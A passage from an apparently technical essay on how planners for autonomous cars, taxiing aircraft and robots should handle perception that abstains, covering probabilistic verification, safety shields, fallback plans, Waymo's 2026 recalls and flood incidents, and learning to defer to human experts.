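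So the one-in-a-million figure should be set aside. The finding that the guard makes the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway is more reliable. It requires only that the network be more accurate on accepted images in roughly every state, and that the aircraft not drift far when it has no estimate. If failures persist, however, up to 18% of trips would end with the pilot taking over. The size of the reduction in taxiway departures is less certain than the reduction itself. The paper calls its analysis "average-case" and reports that the industrial partner cared more about the trends than about the exact probabilities.

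### Separate tables for daylight and darkness

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. A mix with about 43% bright images gives the earlier study's 70.0%.

In the dark, the errors are also biased in one direction. Among images of an aircraft on the line and pointing straight, the network classified 499 correctly but misclassified 621 as on the line and pointing left. An aircraft taxiing at night would tend to get the same wrong estimate repeatedly and steer right each time. The pooled table mixes these images with bright ones at every step, as if the lighting changed at random from one image to the next.

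Watson and colleagues built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and ran it for 20 steps, which they call a scenario. A scenario has a compact summary, consisting of a vector $b$ with the chance of failing from each starting state, and a matrix $A$ with the chance of ending in each of the other states. For two scenarios in a row, the chances of failure are

$$b_1 + A_1 b_2.$$

The first term covers failure in the first scenario. The second term covers an aircraft that gets through the first scenario and then fails in the second, starting from wherever the first left it. The next table gives the worst-case chance of failure over two scenarios for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight.

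| Light | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled images | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the correct value for darkness. A dark stretch followed by a bright one is worse than the reverse, presumably because the darkness leaves the aircraft off the line when the bright stretch begins.

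If the order of the scenarios isn't known in advance, the method can still give an upper limit on the probability of failure. Suppose that a scenario of either kind, started from any condition in some set, fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, and that an aircraft that gets through ends in the same set. Then $k$ scenarios in any order fail with probability at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. For bright and dark scenarios together, Watson and colleagues could show this for $\epsilon = 0.306$, which gives a limit of 84% for five scenarios. That is too loose for a safety case, and they advise treating such high figures cautiously because their models are coarse. For bright scenarios alone, $\epsilon$ can be 0.01, which gives a limit of 9.6% for ten.

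They analysed a simulated model racing car in the same way, with a left turn, a right turn and a straight as the conditions. With a good start, the worst-case chance of failure over four segments was 0% on straights, 6.9% on right turns and 33.8% on left turns.

Abstention fits this method easily, because the set of possible network outputs need not be the same as the set of true states. "Abstain" becomes one more column in each table, with its own frequency for each position and lighting condition, and the controller needs a rule for what to do when the network abstains. If the system aborts after $M$ abstentions in a row, the state must also include a count of consecutive abstentions.

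But modelling bright and dark conditions separately would not be enough to correct the estimated chance of aborting. Suppose the guard rejects 5% of bright images and 28% of dark ones, which averages to about 18%. The probability of ten rejections in a row in the dark would be $0.28^{10}$, or about 3 in a million. That is about a hundred times the earlier figure but still far below the probability under persistent glare, because the calculation treats rejections in the dark as independent. The engineer would have to add glare as a separate condition, in which almost every reading fails, and find out how often it occurs and how long it lasts.

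### Ranges instead of single figures

Even a separate table for each condition contains only estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate a confidence interval for the chance of leaving the taxiway, but the calculation did not finish within two hours when it covered more than four steps. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) represent this uncertainty by replacing each entry in the table with a range of probabilities. The model checker then searches these ranges for the values that make the system least safe.

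Their example is a car that brakes automatically for a stationary obstacle. The detector either finds the obstacle or does not, and if it doesn't, the car does not brake. They build the ranges in three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into intervals, such as 5 metres each.
2. For each interval, compute binomial confidence limits for the detection rate, with the permitted chance of error divided by the number of intervals.
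3. Widen each range by the amount that a smooth curve, fitted to all the data, changes within the interval.

Suppose there are ten intervals and the detector finds the obstacle in 80 of the 100 images for one of them. For 95% confidence across all ten intervals, the range for that interval's detection probability is roughly 0.66 to 0.90. If the fitted curve rises by 0.05 from the far end of the interval to the near end, the range becomes 0.61 to 0.95. The ranges for short intervals need little widening, but these intervals contain fewer images, so their confidence limits are further apart.

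Cleaveland and colleagues tested this in the CARLA driving simulator with YOLO11, a widely used object detector. They drove towards a parked car 500 times at a steady 6 metres a second, which produced 181,000 images for the table. They then ran 500 trials with the braking system on, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres a second, and the car crashed in 330 of them. For every interval width they tried, their model's range for the probability of a safe stop contained the observed result, while a model with single detection rates, as in earlier work, never did.

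The method guarantees that the range is right with the stated confidence, as long as the fitted curve does not understate how much the detection rate changes within an interval. If the intervals are wide, the range can be too broad to be of much use. The confidence limits also assume that the images are independent, but the 181,000 images come from 500 runs, each with about 360 near-identical views of the same car.

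The method allows any fixed list of outputs, so "abstain" could be a third one beside "obstacle" and "no obstacle". It would have its own range at each distance, and the braking rule would need a response to it. If the system did not brake when it abstained, an abstention would have the same effect as a missed obstacle, and adding it would change nothing. If the system braked lightly, the model checker would search for the worst case, with as many missed obstacles and as few abstentions as the ranges allow.

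A range of probabilities allows for uncertainty about the abstention rate, but it does not account for runs of failures because the model still treats each output as independent. If the probability of abstaining lies between 0.11 and 0.25, the worst-case probability of ten abstentions in a row is $0.25^{10}$, about one in a million.

### Checking the table in a new place

A range of error rates estimated at one airport may be wrong at another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a score for how well the old ranges fit data from a new environment. At each position, they count how often each estimate occurs in the new data. They use these counts to derive a probability distribution over the possible error rates, draw many sets of rates from it, and record what share of the sets falls inside the old ranges.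 The system's score is the median of these shares over all positions.

One of their tests involves an agent that moves towards a goal it can locate only approximately. In four runs under the original conditions, the check's score was between 0.65 and 0.78. They then shifted the location estimates by various large amounts, so that the agent reached the goal in only 2.5% to 50.5% of attempts, and the score was 0 in all ten cases. They left out smaller shifts, which they could not clearly class as inside or outside the model, so the test does not show how the score responds to a slight change.

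The guaranteed chance of success depends heavily on how finely the model divides the space. With the same agent and perception, it was 3.6% for squares 1 unit wide and 69.5% for squares 0.75 wide. A low guarantee may therefore reflect a coarse model rather than a dangerous system. Finer squares need more data and computing, and Peper and colleagues name scale as the main limitation of their method.

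The check could cover abstention by counting "abstain" as a possible estimate at each position. Suppose the guard rejected 18 of 100 images at some position in the old environment, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 27% for the rejection rate. If it rejects 40 of 100 in the new environment, almost none of the sampled sets will fall within that interval, and the score for that position will be close to 0. This would happen even if the network were as accurate as before on the images it accepts, so the check could reveal a loss of coverage that a test of selective risk would miss.

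The median can hide such a loss because it doesn't depend on how low the scores are in the bottom half of positions. Peper and colleagues chose it because positions with little data get low scores even when nothing has changed. But in the taxiing example, those positions include the one where the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, and there six of nine estimates lead off the taxiway. Their guarantee for a new environment requires the lowest score rather than the median.

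The score also depends only on how often each output occurs at a position, not on the order of the outputs. Suppose the guard rejected 18% of images at both airports, one at a time at the first but in long runs of glare at the second. The counts would match, so the old model would appear to fit, including its estimate of the chance of aborting, even if that estimate was wrong.

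## What must a planner do when perception abstains?

A car's throttle, brake and steering are always in some position, even when its classifier abstains, so some action follows every abstention. If the designer hasn't chosen that action, a default setting determines it.

### Guards turn "undecided" into yes or no

Planners often use rules of the form "do this if that holds". Programmers call the condition a guard. Two such rules for the crossing are:

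- proceed only if the crossing is clear;
- brake only if perception confirms a pedestrian.

If perception always outputs yes or no, the two rules are equivalent. They differ when it abstains.

| "There is a pedestrian on the crossing" | Proceed only if clear | Brake only if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| T | brake | brake |
| F | proceed | proceed |
| U | brake | proceed |

The "proceed" rule treats U as "not clear", so the car brakes when the crossing program abstains. The "brake" rule treats U as "no pedestrian", so the car drives on. Suppose the program abstains on 200 images, 40 of which show a pedestrian. The car with the "proceed" rule then brakes for an empty crossing 160 times, and the car with the "brake" rule drives on towards a person 40 times. Both cars have 80% coverage and 1% selective risk, so a buyer can't use these figures to tell them apart.

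A planner may have one rule for proceeding and another for braking, perhaps because two teams wrote them. When perception abstains, the conditions for both rules may fail, and the car then keeps its speed, as it would if the rule for proceeding had applied.

If the planner can only proceed or brake, the third output is redundant. An abstention has the same effect as "clear" if the planner responds by proceeding, and the same effect as "pedestrian" if it responds by braking. This also changes the earlier calculation, which gave an abstention a fixed loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 5. If abstaining makes the car brake, its loss is also 5 whenever the crossing is empty. Abstaining is worthwhile only if it leads to an action that neither answer would trigger, and the natural candidate is to keep going for a moment and look again.

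### The abstention budget

The car can wait for another image only while it can still stop. At speed $v$ and with braking at a constant rate $a$, it needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop. If the crossing is $d$ metres ahead, the time it can wait is

$$t = \frac{d - v^2/2a}{v}.$$

At 15 m/s with braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 18.75 metres to stop. If the crossing is 40 metres ahead, the car can travel another 21.25 metres, or about 1.4 seconds, before it must brake. At ten images a second, this gives the planner an abstention budget of 14 abstentions in a row. The budget depends heavily on the conditions.

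| Situation, with the crossing 40 m ahead | Time to wait | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² | 1.42 s | 14 |
| The same, with 0.3 s before the brakes act | 1.12 s | 11 |
| 15 m/s on a wet road, braking at 3 m/s² | 0.17 s | 1 |
| 10 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² | 3.17 s | 31 |
| 15 m/s, slowing gently at 2 m/s² from the first abstention | 2.56 s | 25 |

Rain smears the lens and lengthens the braking distance at the same time. Slowing gently from the first abstention has little downside and nearly doubles the budget.

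As on the taxiway, the danger is a long run of abstentions. If the program abstains on 20% of images and each abstention has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of 14 in a row is $0.2 \times 0.9^{13}$, or about 5%, so about one approach in twenty would end in hard braking. If it took 25 abstentions in a row to trigger hard braking, the chance would fall to 1.6%.

A correct "clear" can become false before the car reaches the crossing. From the last point at which it could have stopped, the car takes another 1.25 seconds to get there, and someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.75 metres in that time. The planner therefore needs to know whether anyone could be in the car's path within 1.25 seconds. The man with one foot on the kerb could be, so the car can act without settling whether he counts as being on the crossing, though perception still has to locate him.

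### Actions that are safe in every remaining state

The designer of a guard decides by hand what U should mean. A shield, which is a program that blocks unsafe actions before they reach the controls, can work this out from a model of the vehicle. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build one in three steps:

1. For each true state and each action, calculate the chance of a failure within the next few steps if the system takes that action and then steers as well as possible with perfect perception. Permit the action in that state if the chance is at most $\lambda$.
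2. Use conformal prediction to make the classifier return a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability.
3. At each moment, allow only the actions that are permitted in every state of the set.

The shield applies the test from the thorough semantics to the claim "this action is safe", which must hold in every state in the set. For a complete abstention, the set contains every state. If the set at the crossing is {pedestrian, clear}, proceeding is safe in only one state and braking is safe in both, so the shield enforces "proceed only if clear" without a separate rule. If the set also contains a state with a lorry close behind, hard braking may fail the test too.

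Sometimes no action passes. If the set for a taxiing aircraft contains both "far left, pointing left" and "far right, pointing right", the aircraft must steer right in one state and left in the other. Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck. They tested the shield on a simulated robot following a taxiway, with 15 possible states. Raising the confidence level for the sets made failures rarer, but it also enlarged the sets, so the robot got stuck more often. They mention taking another reading, going straight, halting or alerting an operator as possible responses, but leave the choice outside the scope of their work. The shield therefore determines what to do under U only in some cases, and the designer must decide the rest.

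The paper's guarantees are also limited. It proves that with perfect perception, and if the system never gets stuck, the chance of failure within $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and 30 steps, that bound is 96%. There is no such proof yet for imperfect perception. One obstacle is that a shield changes where the robot goes, so its images may no longer resemble the calibration images.

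The shield in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses the classifier's past outputs as well as its current one. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models a controller that sees only noisy signs of the true state. The shield tracks a range for the probability of each state and allows a range for each of the classifier's error rates, because these are estimated from limited data.

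Their worked example has two unnamed states, which could just as well be a clear crossing and one with a pedestrian. Suppose the probability of "clear" is between 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier then outputs "clear", as it does on 70% to 90% of clear crossings and on 20% to 40% of the others. The lowest possible new probability is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.54,$$

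and the highest is 27/31, or about 0.87. If the shield requires a probability of at least 0.6 for an action that is safe only on a clear crossing, it blocks the action, because the true value could be 0.54.

An abstention can enter the same formula as one more possible output. Suppose the classifier abstains on 10% to 30% of images, whether or not a pedestrian is present. The shield has to allow for a rate of 10% in one state and 30% in the other, so a single abstention widens the range for the probability of "clear" from 0.4–0.6 to 0.18–0.82, and a second widens it to 0.07–0.93. If the two rates were known to be equal, an abstention would leave that probability unchanged. The shield also lets the rates differ from step to step, which makes it robust but means that a short run of abstentions erases most of the information from earlier outputs.

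Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields in simulations of a 20-step taxiing task and of a grid with obstacles, where 50 positions produce only three different observations. The table gives the share of 200 runs with each outcome, at the setting that gave each shield its fewest failures.

| Shield uses | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Taxiing: completed | Grid: failed | Grid: stuck | Grid: completed |
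|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | 1–2% | 98–99% | about 0% |
| All outputs, single error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| All outputs, ranges of error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The shield with ranges looks best on the taxiing task, but it still failed in a quarter of the runs and got stuck, with no permitted action, in another fifth. On the grid it failed less often but got stuck in many more runs. When the settings were chosen to complete as many runs as possible, simpler shields usually did better on both tasks. In a separate comparison on taxiing data, the conformal shield at its safest setting failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. Some of the failures may be due to the test set-up, which replaced a blocked action with a random permitted one.

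The paper also tested an older kind of shield that considers which states are possible but not how probable they are. On the taxiing task, this shield blocked almost every run from the start, because it gave a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 the same weight as one with a probability of 49%. The rule "safe in every state not ruled out" is therefore usable only if perception rules out many states, which it fails to do when it abstains.

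### Keeping an escape plan ready

A system is much less likely to get stuck if it never enters a situation that it can't leave without perception. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, build this into the planner. (MPC, model predictive control, means planning several steps ahead, carrying out only the first step, and planning again.) Each cycle goes as follows:

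1. Make a normal plan from the camera network's estimates.
2. Make an escape plan that uses only sensors independent of the network, such as those for speed, and that ends in a safe state despite any wind or estimation error within set limits.
3. Require both plans to begin with the same action, and carry out that action.
4. If a monitor reports at the next step that the network has become unreliable, follow the rest of the escape plan. Otherwise start again.

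This works because the plans for both futures share a first action. The planner must act before it is clear whether perception will fail a moment later, so that action has to suit either case. The planner may not take a step that leaves no escape plan.

The escape plan has to end in what the paper calls a recovery set. Let $f$ give the next state, $g(x)$ the readings of the remaining sensors in state $x$, and $\pi_R$ a fixed rule that chooses actions from those readings. A set of safe states $\mathcal{X}_R$ is a recovery set if

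$$f(x, \pi_R(g(x)), w) \in \mathcal{X}_R$$

for every state $x$ in the set and every disturbance $w$ up to the assumed limit. In other words, the robot can stay there indefinitely without the camera. A drone that has landed in a field with its motors off is an example, but a hovering drone is not, because wind would carry it off and it could not see where.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road without landing on it. With an escape plan ready before its camera failed, the drone slowed down and stayed within reach of the landing area on its own side, then crossed once it had a path to the landing area on the far side. A drone that worked out its escape only after the camera had failed came down on the road.

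The 14-image budget is a special case. The escape plan at the crossing is to brake, and its recovery set is a standstill before the white stripes. The budget lasts as long as the car can still stop there. The car can check this with only wheel sensors and a map, so it can keep checking while the pedestrian detector abstains.

Sinha and colleagues also solve the problem that consecutive images are not independent, which affected the earlier tests. They calibrate the monitor on whole runs, which are independent of each other, and use only the first moment in each run when the network's error exceeds the tolerance. The method needs at least 20 recorded runs with a fault to limit missed faults to 5%, and at least 1,000 to limit them to 0.1%.

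The method was tested on a simulated aircraft whose network had been trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings. Rain, snow or darkness could set in during a run, and the escape plan was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, with a 10% tolerance for missed faults, the aircraft never left the runway in 900 tests. In more than 80% of the runs that ended in an emergency stop, it would otherwise have done so. The guarantee holds only if the weather in use follows the same distribution as in the calibration runs.

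However, the method cannot return to normal operation after an alarm. If every abstention counted as an alarm, a crossing program that abstains on 20% of images would soon stop the car permanently, so the planner has to wait out short gaps before raising one. The aircraft's recovery set also ignores other traffic, even though a stationary aircraft on a runway could be very unsafe.

### Ordered fallbacks and holds

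Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, written at a Chinese robotics company, set out what a robot should do when a shield rejects every candidate action. It tries four fallbacks in order:

1. Stop, with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance for every state in which the robot may operate.
2. Back up to the most recent state in which some action was allowed.
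3. Plan again with more candidates and a shorter horizon.
4. Ask a person to take over.

The order of fallbacks needs a clearer rule for when the robot should move to the next one. The first fallback, stopping, is always possible by assumption, so a robot that moved on only when a fallback failed would never get past it. Presumably it moves on when it has stopped safely but can't resume its task.

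The shield requires that the robot can still carry out the braking manoeuvre after each short stretch of movement. It therefore rejects an action that would bring the robot too close to a wall at speed, even if the action itself causes no collision.

Zhong and colleagues also require designers to report how often the robot uses each fallback, because a robot can have few collisions by stopping constantly. In their simulations of a robot arm, choosing at random among the actions that passed the shield led to collisions in 7% of runs, compared with 9% for a learned ranking without a shield. But the random choice completed only 31% of tasks and got stuck in 22% of runs.

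*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses three truth values directly for tasks that include irreversible steps. Its software controls repair robots at a base on the Moon and labels each relevant fact T, F or U. The software may take a reversible action assuming that an undecided fact is true, because a mistake then only wastes time. It may take an irreversible action only after it has measured every precondition.

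In their main example, a module in a power unit has failed, and the only good replacements are in units that are switched on. Removing one permanently damages its connector, so the robot needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes. It sends the request and, while it waits, removes the failed module, which it can do safely. Earth will soon set below the horizon, so the robot must send the request no later than the time of Earth-set minus the time a reply takes. The abstention budget has the same structure, with the crossing in place of the horizon.

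Unlike the monitors in the earlier chapter on truth values, this system can withdraw a verdict. After each action, its sensors classify the result as verified, refuted or unverified, and an unverified result resets the fact to U even if it was T before. If the planner can find a plan whenever one exists, each run ends either with a goal confirmed by measurements or in a "certified hold".

In 21,000 simulated trials with correct measurements, the software never took a hazardous action, while a rule that always acts on assumptions did so in 7% of the trials. The software's median run took only 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a rule that verifies the preconditions of every action, reversible or not.

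The same distinction applies to the car. Driving on is reversible until the last point at which the car can stop, and irreversible after that. The planner can therefore keep driving through abstentions at 30 metres, but it must have a "clear" at 18.75 metres. The proof for the lunar robots assumes that measurements are never wrong, whereas a classifier with a selective risk of 1% sometimes returns a wrong "clear". The rule handles abstentions but does not reduce the errors on accepted images.

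### Four obligations and the minimal risk condition

These methods suggest that a planner needs four things whenever perception can abstain: a deadline after which it stops waiting, a fallback that works without the missing answer, a safe state in which the fallback ends, and a limit on how often all this may happen. The methods provide these to varying degrees.

| Method | Deadline | Fallback without the answer | Safe end state | Limit on frequency |
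|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shields (Scarbro and colleagues; Scarbro and Mangal) | None | Only if some action is safe in all remaining states | None when stuck | Measured, no limit |
| Escape plans (Sinha and colleagues) | Implied by the escape plan | Yes | Recovery set | False alarms measured, no limit |
| Ordered fallbacks (Zhong and colleagues) | Implied by the stopping check | Yes | Checked stop | Must report each fallback's frequency |
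| Lunar repairs (Huang and colleagues) | Latest time for each measurement | Reversible work | Certified hold | Delay measured, no limit |

Regulators already have terms for part of this. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, number 2022/1426, requires a vehicle that can't continue its trip to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, describes a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must slow down in its lane, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

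The minimal risk condition is a safe end state, the manoeuvre is a fallback, and the ten-second deadline applies to the driver. Neither regulation appears to set a limit on how long a car may keep driving while its perception returns no answer, so a manufacturer has to derive that limit from braking distances. At the UN deceleration limit of 4 m/s², the crossing budget would fall from 14 images to 7, although the UN regulation applies only to roads without pedestrians. Neither regulation appears to cap the number of minimal risk stops, so a vehicle that made one at every second junction could still satisfy the definition each time.

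### Flooded streets

Events in 2026 tested Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, on all four obligations. In May, Waymo reported a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), as US law requires of manufacturers. According to the filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars on faster roads "may slow but not stop" when they detect a "potentially untraversable" flooded lane. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

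It followed an event on 20 April, when a car without passengers came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. At 40 mph, a car needs about 27 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², and 53 metres at 3 m/s². Slowing down was a sensible way to gain time, but the car then went ahead without establishing that it could get through. It behaved as if its planner followed the rule "stop only if the water is certainly too deep".

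That is an inference, because the filing does not include the perception system's internal output and the field for the cause of the defect is blank. The classifier may have abstained, or it may have been confident that there was water and wrong about the depth. Perception may also have worked well and the planner may have given the warning too little weight. "Potentially" may just be the wording of whoever filled in the form.

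Waymo's interim remedy, applied on the same day, used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when the cars could drive, but did not change how a car responds to water. This is a form of abstention for the whole fleet, and a forecast can trigger it without camera input. NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement that the final remedy was still under development and asked for an amended report.

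On 18 November a storm flooded parts of San Francisco, and this time cars did stop. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that halted in front of water spouting from a manhole, blocking one of the few passable lanes and worsening the traffic jam. A passenger elsewhere in the city reported spending an hour and a half in a car that had pulled over more than ten times and could no longer connect to support. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several of the cars caused jams.

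Stopping in front of deep water is a safe end state for the people inside the vehicle. The caution was justified, since the fire department rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater that morning. But stopping was not safe for everyone else on Oak Street, because an ambulance might have needed that lane. A recovery set calculated for a single vehicle leaves out this risk, as does a definition that requires only that the vehicle be stable and stopped.

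The passenger's ride, with a stop about every nine minutes, clearly exceeded the limit on frequency. But a limit for each car would not have been enough. Doubtful scenes, and the cars that stop for them, are scattered across a city on a dry day, while a storm causes the same doubt in many cars at once on the same low-lying streets. Predicting a blocked road would have required an estimate of how many cars were likely to stop on one street within an hour, which averages over cars or trips do not provide. Waymo cars had also worsened traffic during the power cut of December 2025.

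The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the suspension began at around 11 a.m., some 40 minutes after the car stopped on Oak Street, and that a second car was disabled at another junction. Waymo said that it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. When more storms approached, it acted sooner, pausing all San Francisco service indefinitely from 4 a.m. on 23 November (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). That moved the deadline to before the rain, but it meant carrying no passengers.

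### Closed lanes and hand signals

Abstention helps only if something in the scene lowers the program's confidence. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026), Waymo describes six events in April in which its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The report again leaves the field for the cause blank, but it attributes the behaviour to the system "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone.

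The two explanations call for different repairs. A car that gives another hazard priority over the cones may have perceived both correctly, in which case better perception would not help. A car that does not recognise a sign might output "no closure" with high confidence, and then no fallback would start. The new software addresses both problems by improving recognition and changing priorities. It also slows the car when it detects that it "may be" in a construction zone, so the car has a specific response to uncertainty.

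All the cars had this software by the end of June, but the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. One car also tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a freeway and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then withdrew freeway trips nationwide. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways.

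The other recall Rivers describes concerns cars that stopped for a police officer's hand signals but did not stay stopped. Waymo appears to have fixed this in software before it filed the recall. The fault occurred at the end of a fallback, a stage the four obligations don't cover. Sinha and colleagues avoid it by never returning to normal operation, but a taxi has to move off eventually, and the rule for doing so needs a guard too. "Stay until the officer has clearly waved the car on" keeps the car still when the classifier can't interpret a gesture, whereas "Stay while the officer is clearly signalling stop" lets it go as soon as the officer lowers an arm or turns away. The cars behaved as if they followed the second rule, though a classifier that confidently misread the gesture would have produced the same result.

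## What happens when doubtful cases go to people?

The last fallback on Zhong and colleagues' list is to ask a person to take over. This helps only if the person does better on that input than the program would, so the designer needs to know about the person as well as the program. Chow's rule does not account for how well the person does, because it assigns the same loss $c$ to every abstention.

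### Deferring to whoever is more likely to be right

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call their alternative learning to defer. A system defers by abstaining and passing the input to a particular decision-maker, whose answer becomes the system's answer. Their example is a program that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. If it went only by its own uncertainty, it would abstain on those moles, but it should answer if the doctor who would receive them is even worse at recognising that kind.

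Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the exact rule. Let $M$ be the answer the expert would give. If all errors cost the same, the program should defer when

$$\max_y\, p(y \mid x) \le \Pr(M = Y \mid X = x).$$

The left side is the program's chance of being right, and the right side is the expert's. The expert may know things that are not in the image, such as the patient's family history, so the right side is an average over all patients whose image looks like $x$.

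Two invented kinds of mole show how far this can depart from Chow's rule, here with $c = 0.2$.

| | Mole without pigment | Mole with an irregular edge |
|---|---|---|
| Program is right | 70% | 90% |
| Doctor is right | 60% | 97% |
| Chow's rule | abstain | answer |
| Learning to defer | answer | defer |

With 100 moles of each kind, Chow's rule leads to 50 errors, 40 by the doctor and 10 by the program. Learning to defer sends the doctor the kind of mole the program is surer about, which leads to 33 errors, 3 by the doctor and 30 by the program.

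Madras and colleagues prove that the older reject option is the special case of deferral in which the decision-maker has the same expected loss on every input. For example, deferring to a doctor who was right about 80% of every kind of mole would reduce to Chow's rule with $c = 0.2$.

Mozannar and Sontag also allow a charge $c(x)$ for the doctor's time, which the program adds to the doctor's probability of error. With a charge of 0.05, the program still defers on the irregular mole, because the total of 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 is less than its own error probability of 0.10. With a charge of 0.10, the total rises to 0.13, so the program answers.

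To train such a program, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more class. The network computes a softmax share $s_k$ for each real class and a share $s_\bot$ for deferring, and training minimises

$$-\log s_y - \mathbb{1}[M = y]\,\log s_\bot,$$

where $y$ is the correct label. If the expert got a training example wrong, the second term vanishes and the network learns only the class. If the expert got it right, the network is also rewarded for deferring. Let $q$ be the expert's chance of being right. At the minimum, each class has the share $p(y \mid x)/(1+q)$ and deferring has the share $q/(1+q)$. For the mole without pigment, the shares are 0.44 and 0.19 for the two classes and 0.375 for deferring, so the program answers. For the irregular mole they are 0.46, 0.05 and 0.49, so it defers. Training needs only a record of what the expert answered on each example.

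Mozannar and Sontag show that training an ordinary classifier, estimating the doctor's accuracy separately, and comparing the two can fail when the classifier is too simple for the task. Suppose the classifier can separate benign from malignant moles only by a straight line. No straight line works for the larger of two groups of patients, but the doctor makes no mistakes on that group. For the smaller group, a straight line works well. A classifier trained on everyone will probably draw a line that suits neither group. If it learns to classify and to defer at the same time, it can leave the larger group to the doctor and fit the smaller one.

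Under this rule, whether the program abstains depends on who is on duty. If a specialist replaces the doctor, the program should start referring moles to the specialist that it used to classify itself, even though the moles and its estimates are the same. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites papers that extend the method to several experts, data that change over time and limits on workload.

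### How people do on the cases they receive

Applying the rule requires knowing the expert's accuracy on the deferred inputs. Researchers usually estimate it from old records, in which people worked alone and did not know that a program had passed the case to them.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested a program that decided whether images from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal and deferred doubtful ones to people. It deferred when its score fell in a middle range, about 1% of the time. For a month's images, this cut the human work from about 302 hours to at most 3. On the test images, the program was right on 97.8% of those it accepted and 57.7% of the 1,297 it deferred.

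The experimenters then recruited 198 people online and showed each 80 deferred images, chosen so that the program was wrong about half of them. Each image came with one of four messages. The paper gives the first two figures below, and the other two follow from its averages.

| Message with the image | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only that the program deferred | 61.9% |
| None | 58.4% |
| That it deferred, and what it would have predicted | about 59% |
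| Only what it predicted | about 56.5% |

People were more accurate when told that the program had deferred, perhaps because they took the image to be difficult and looked harder. Telling them the program's prediction made them less accurate. On images the program had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% with the other messages. Correct predictions raised accuracy less than wrong ones lowered it, because people already agreed with the program on most of the images it got right.

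Even the best message left people wrong on 38% of the images. In the original wildlife project, individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of all images, so a designer who used that figure for the deferred ones would have been badly misled. People and the program tend to find the same images hard. Averaged over the two conditions without a prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the images the program got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. If we weight these figures by the program's real 57.7% accuracy on deferred images, people would be right about 60% of the time, only two points better than the program. (The people in the experiment were not the volunteers whose labels Bondi and colleagues used to set the rule, and experienced volunteers might do better.)

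Telling people that a program has deferred to them can also do harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied 259 clinicians who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or a combination, and each condition has its own treatment. Every clinician handled three cases alone and then six with a program that scored each of the three conditions. For about half of the clinicians, the program withheld all of its wrong scores and a few right ones, and instead showed the message "the model defers to you".

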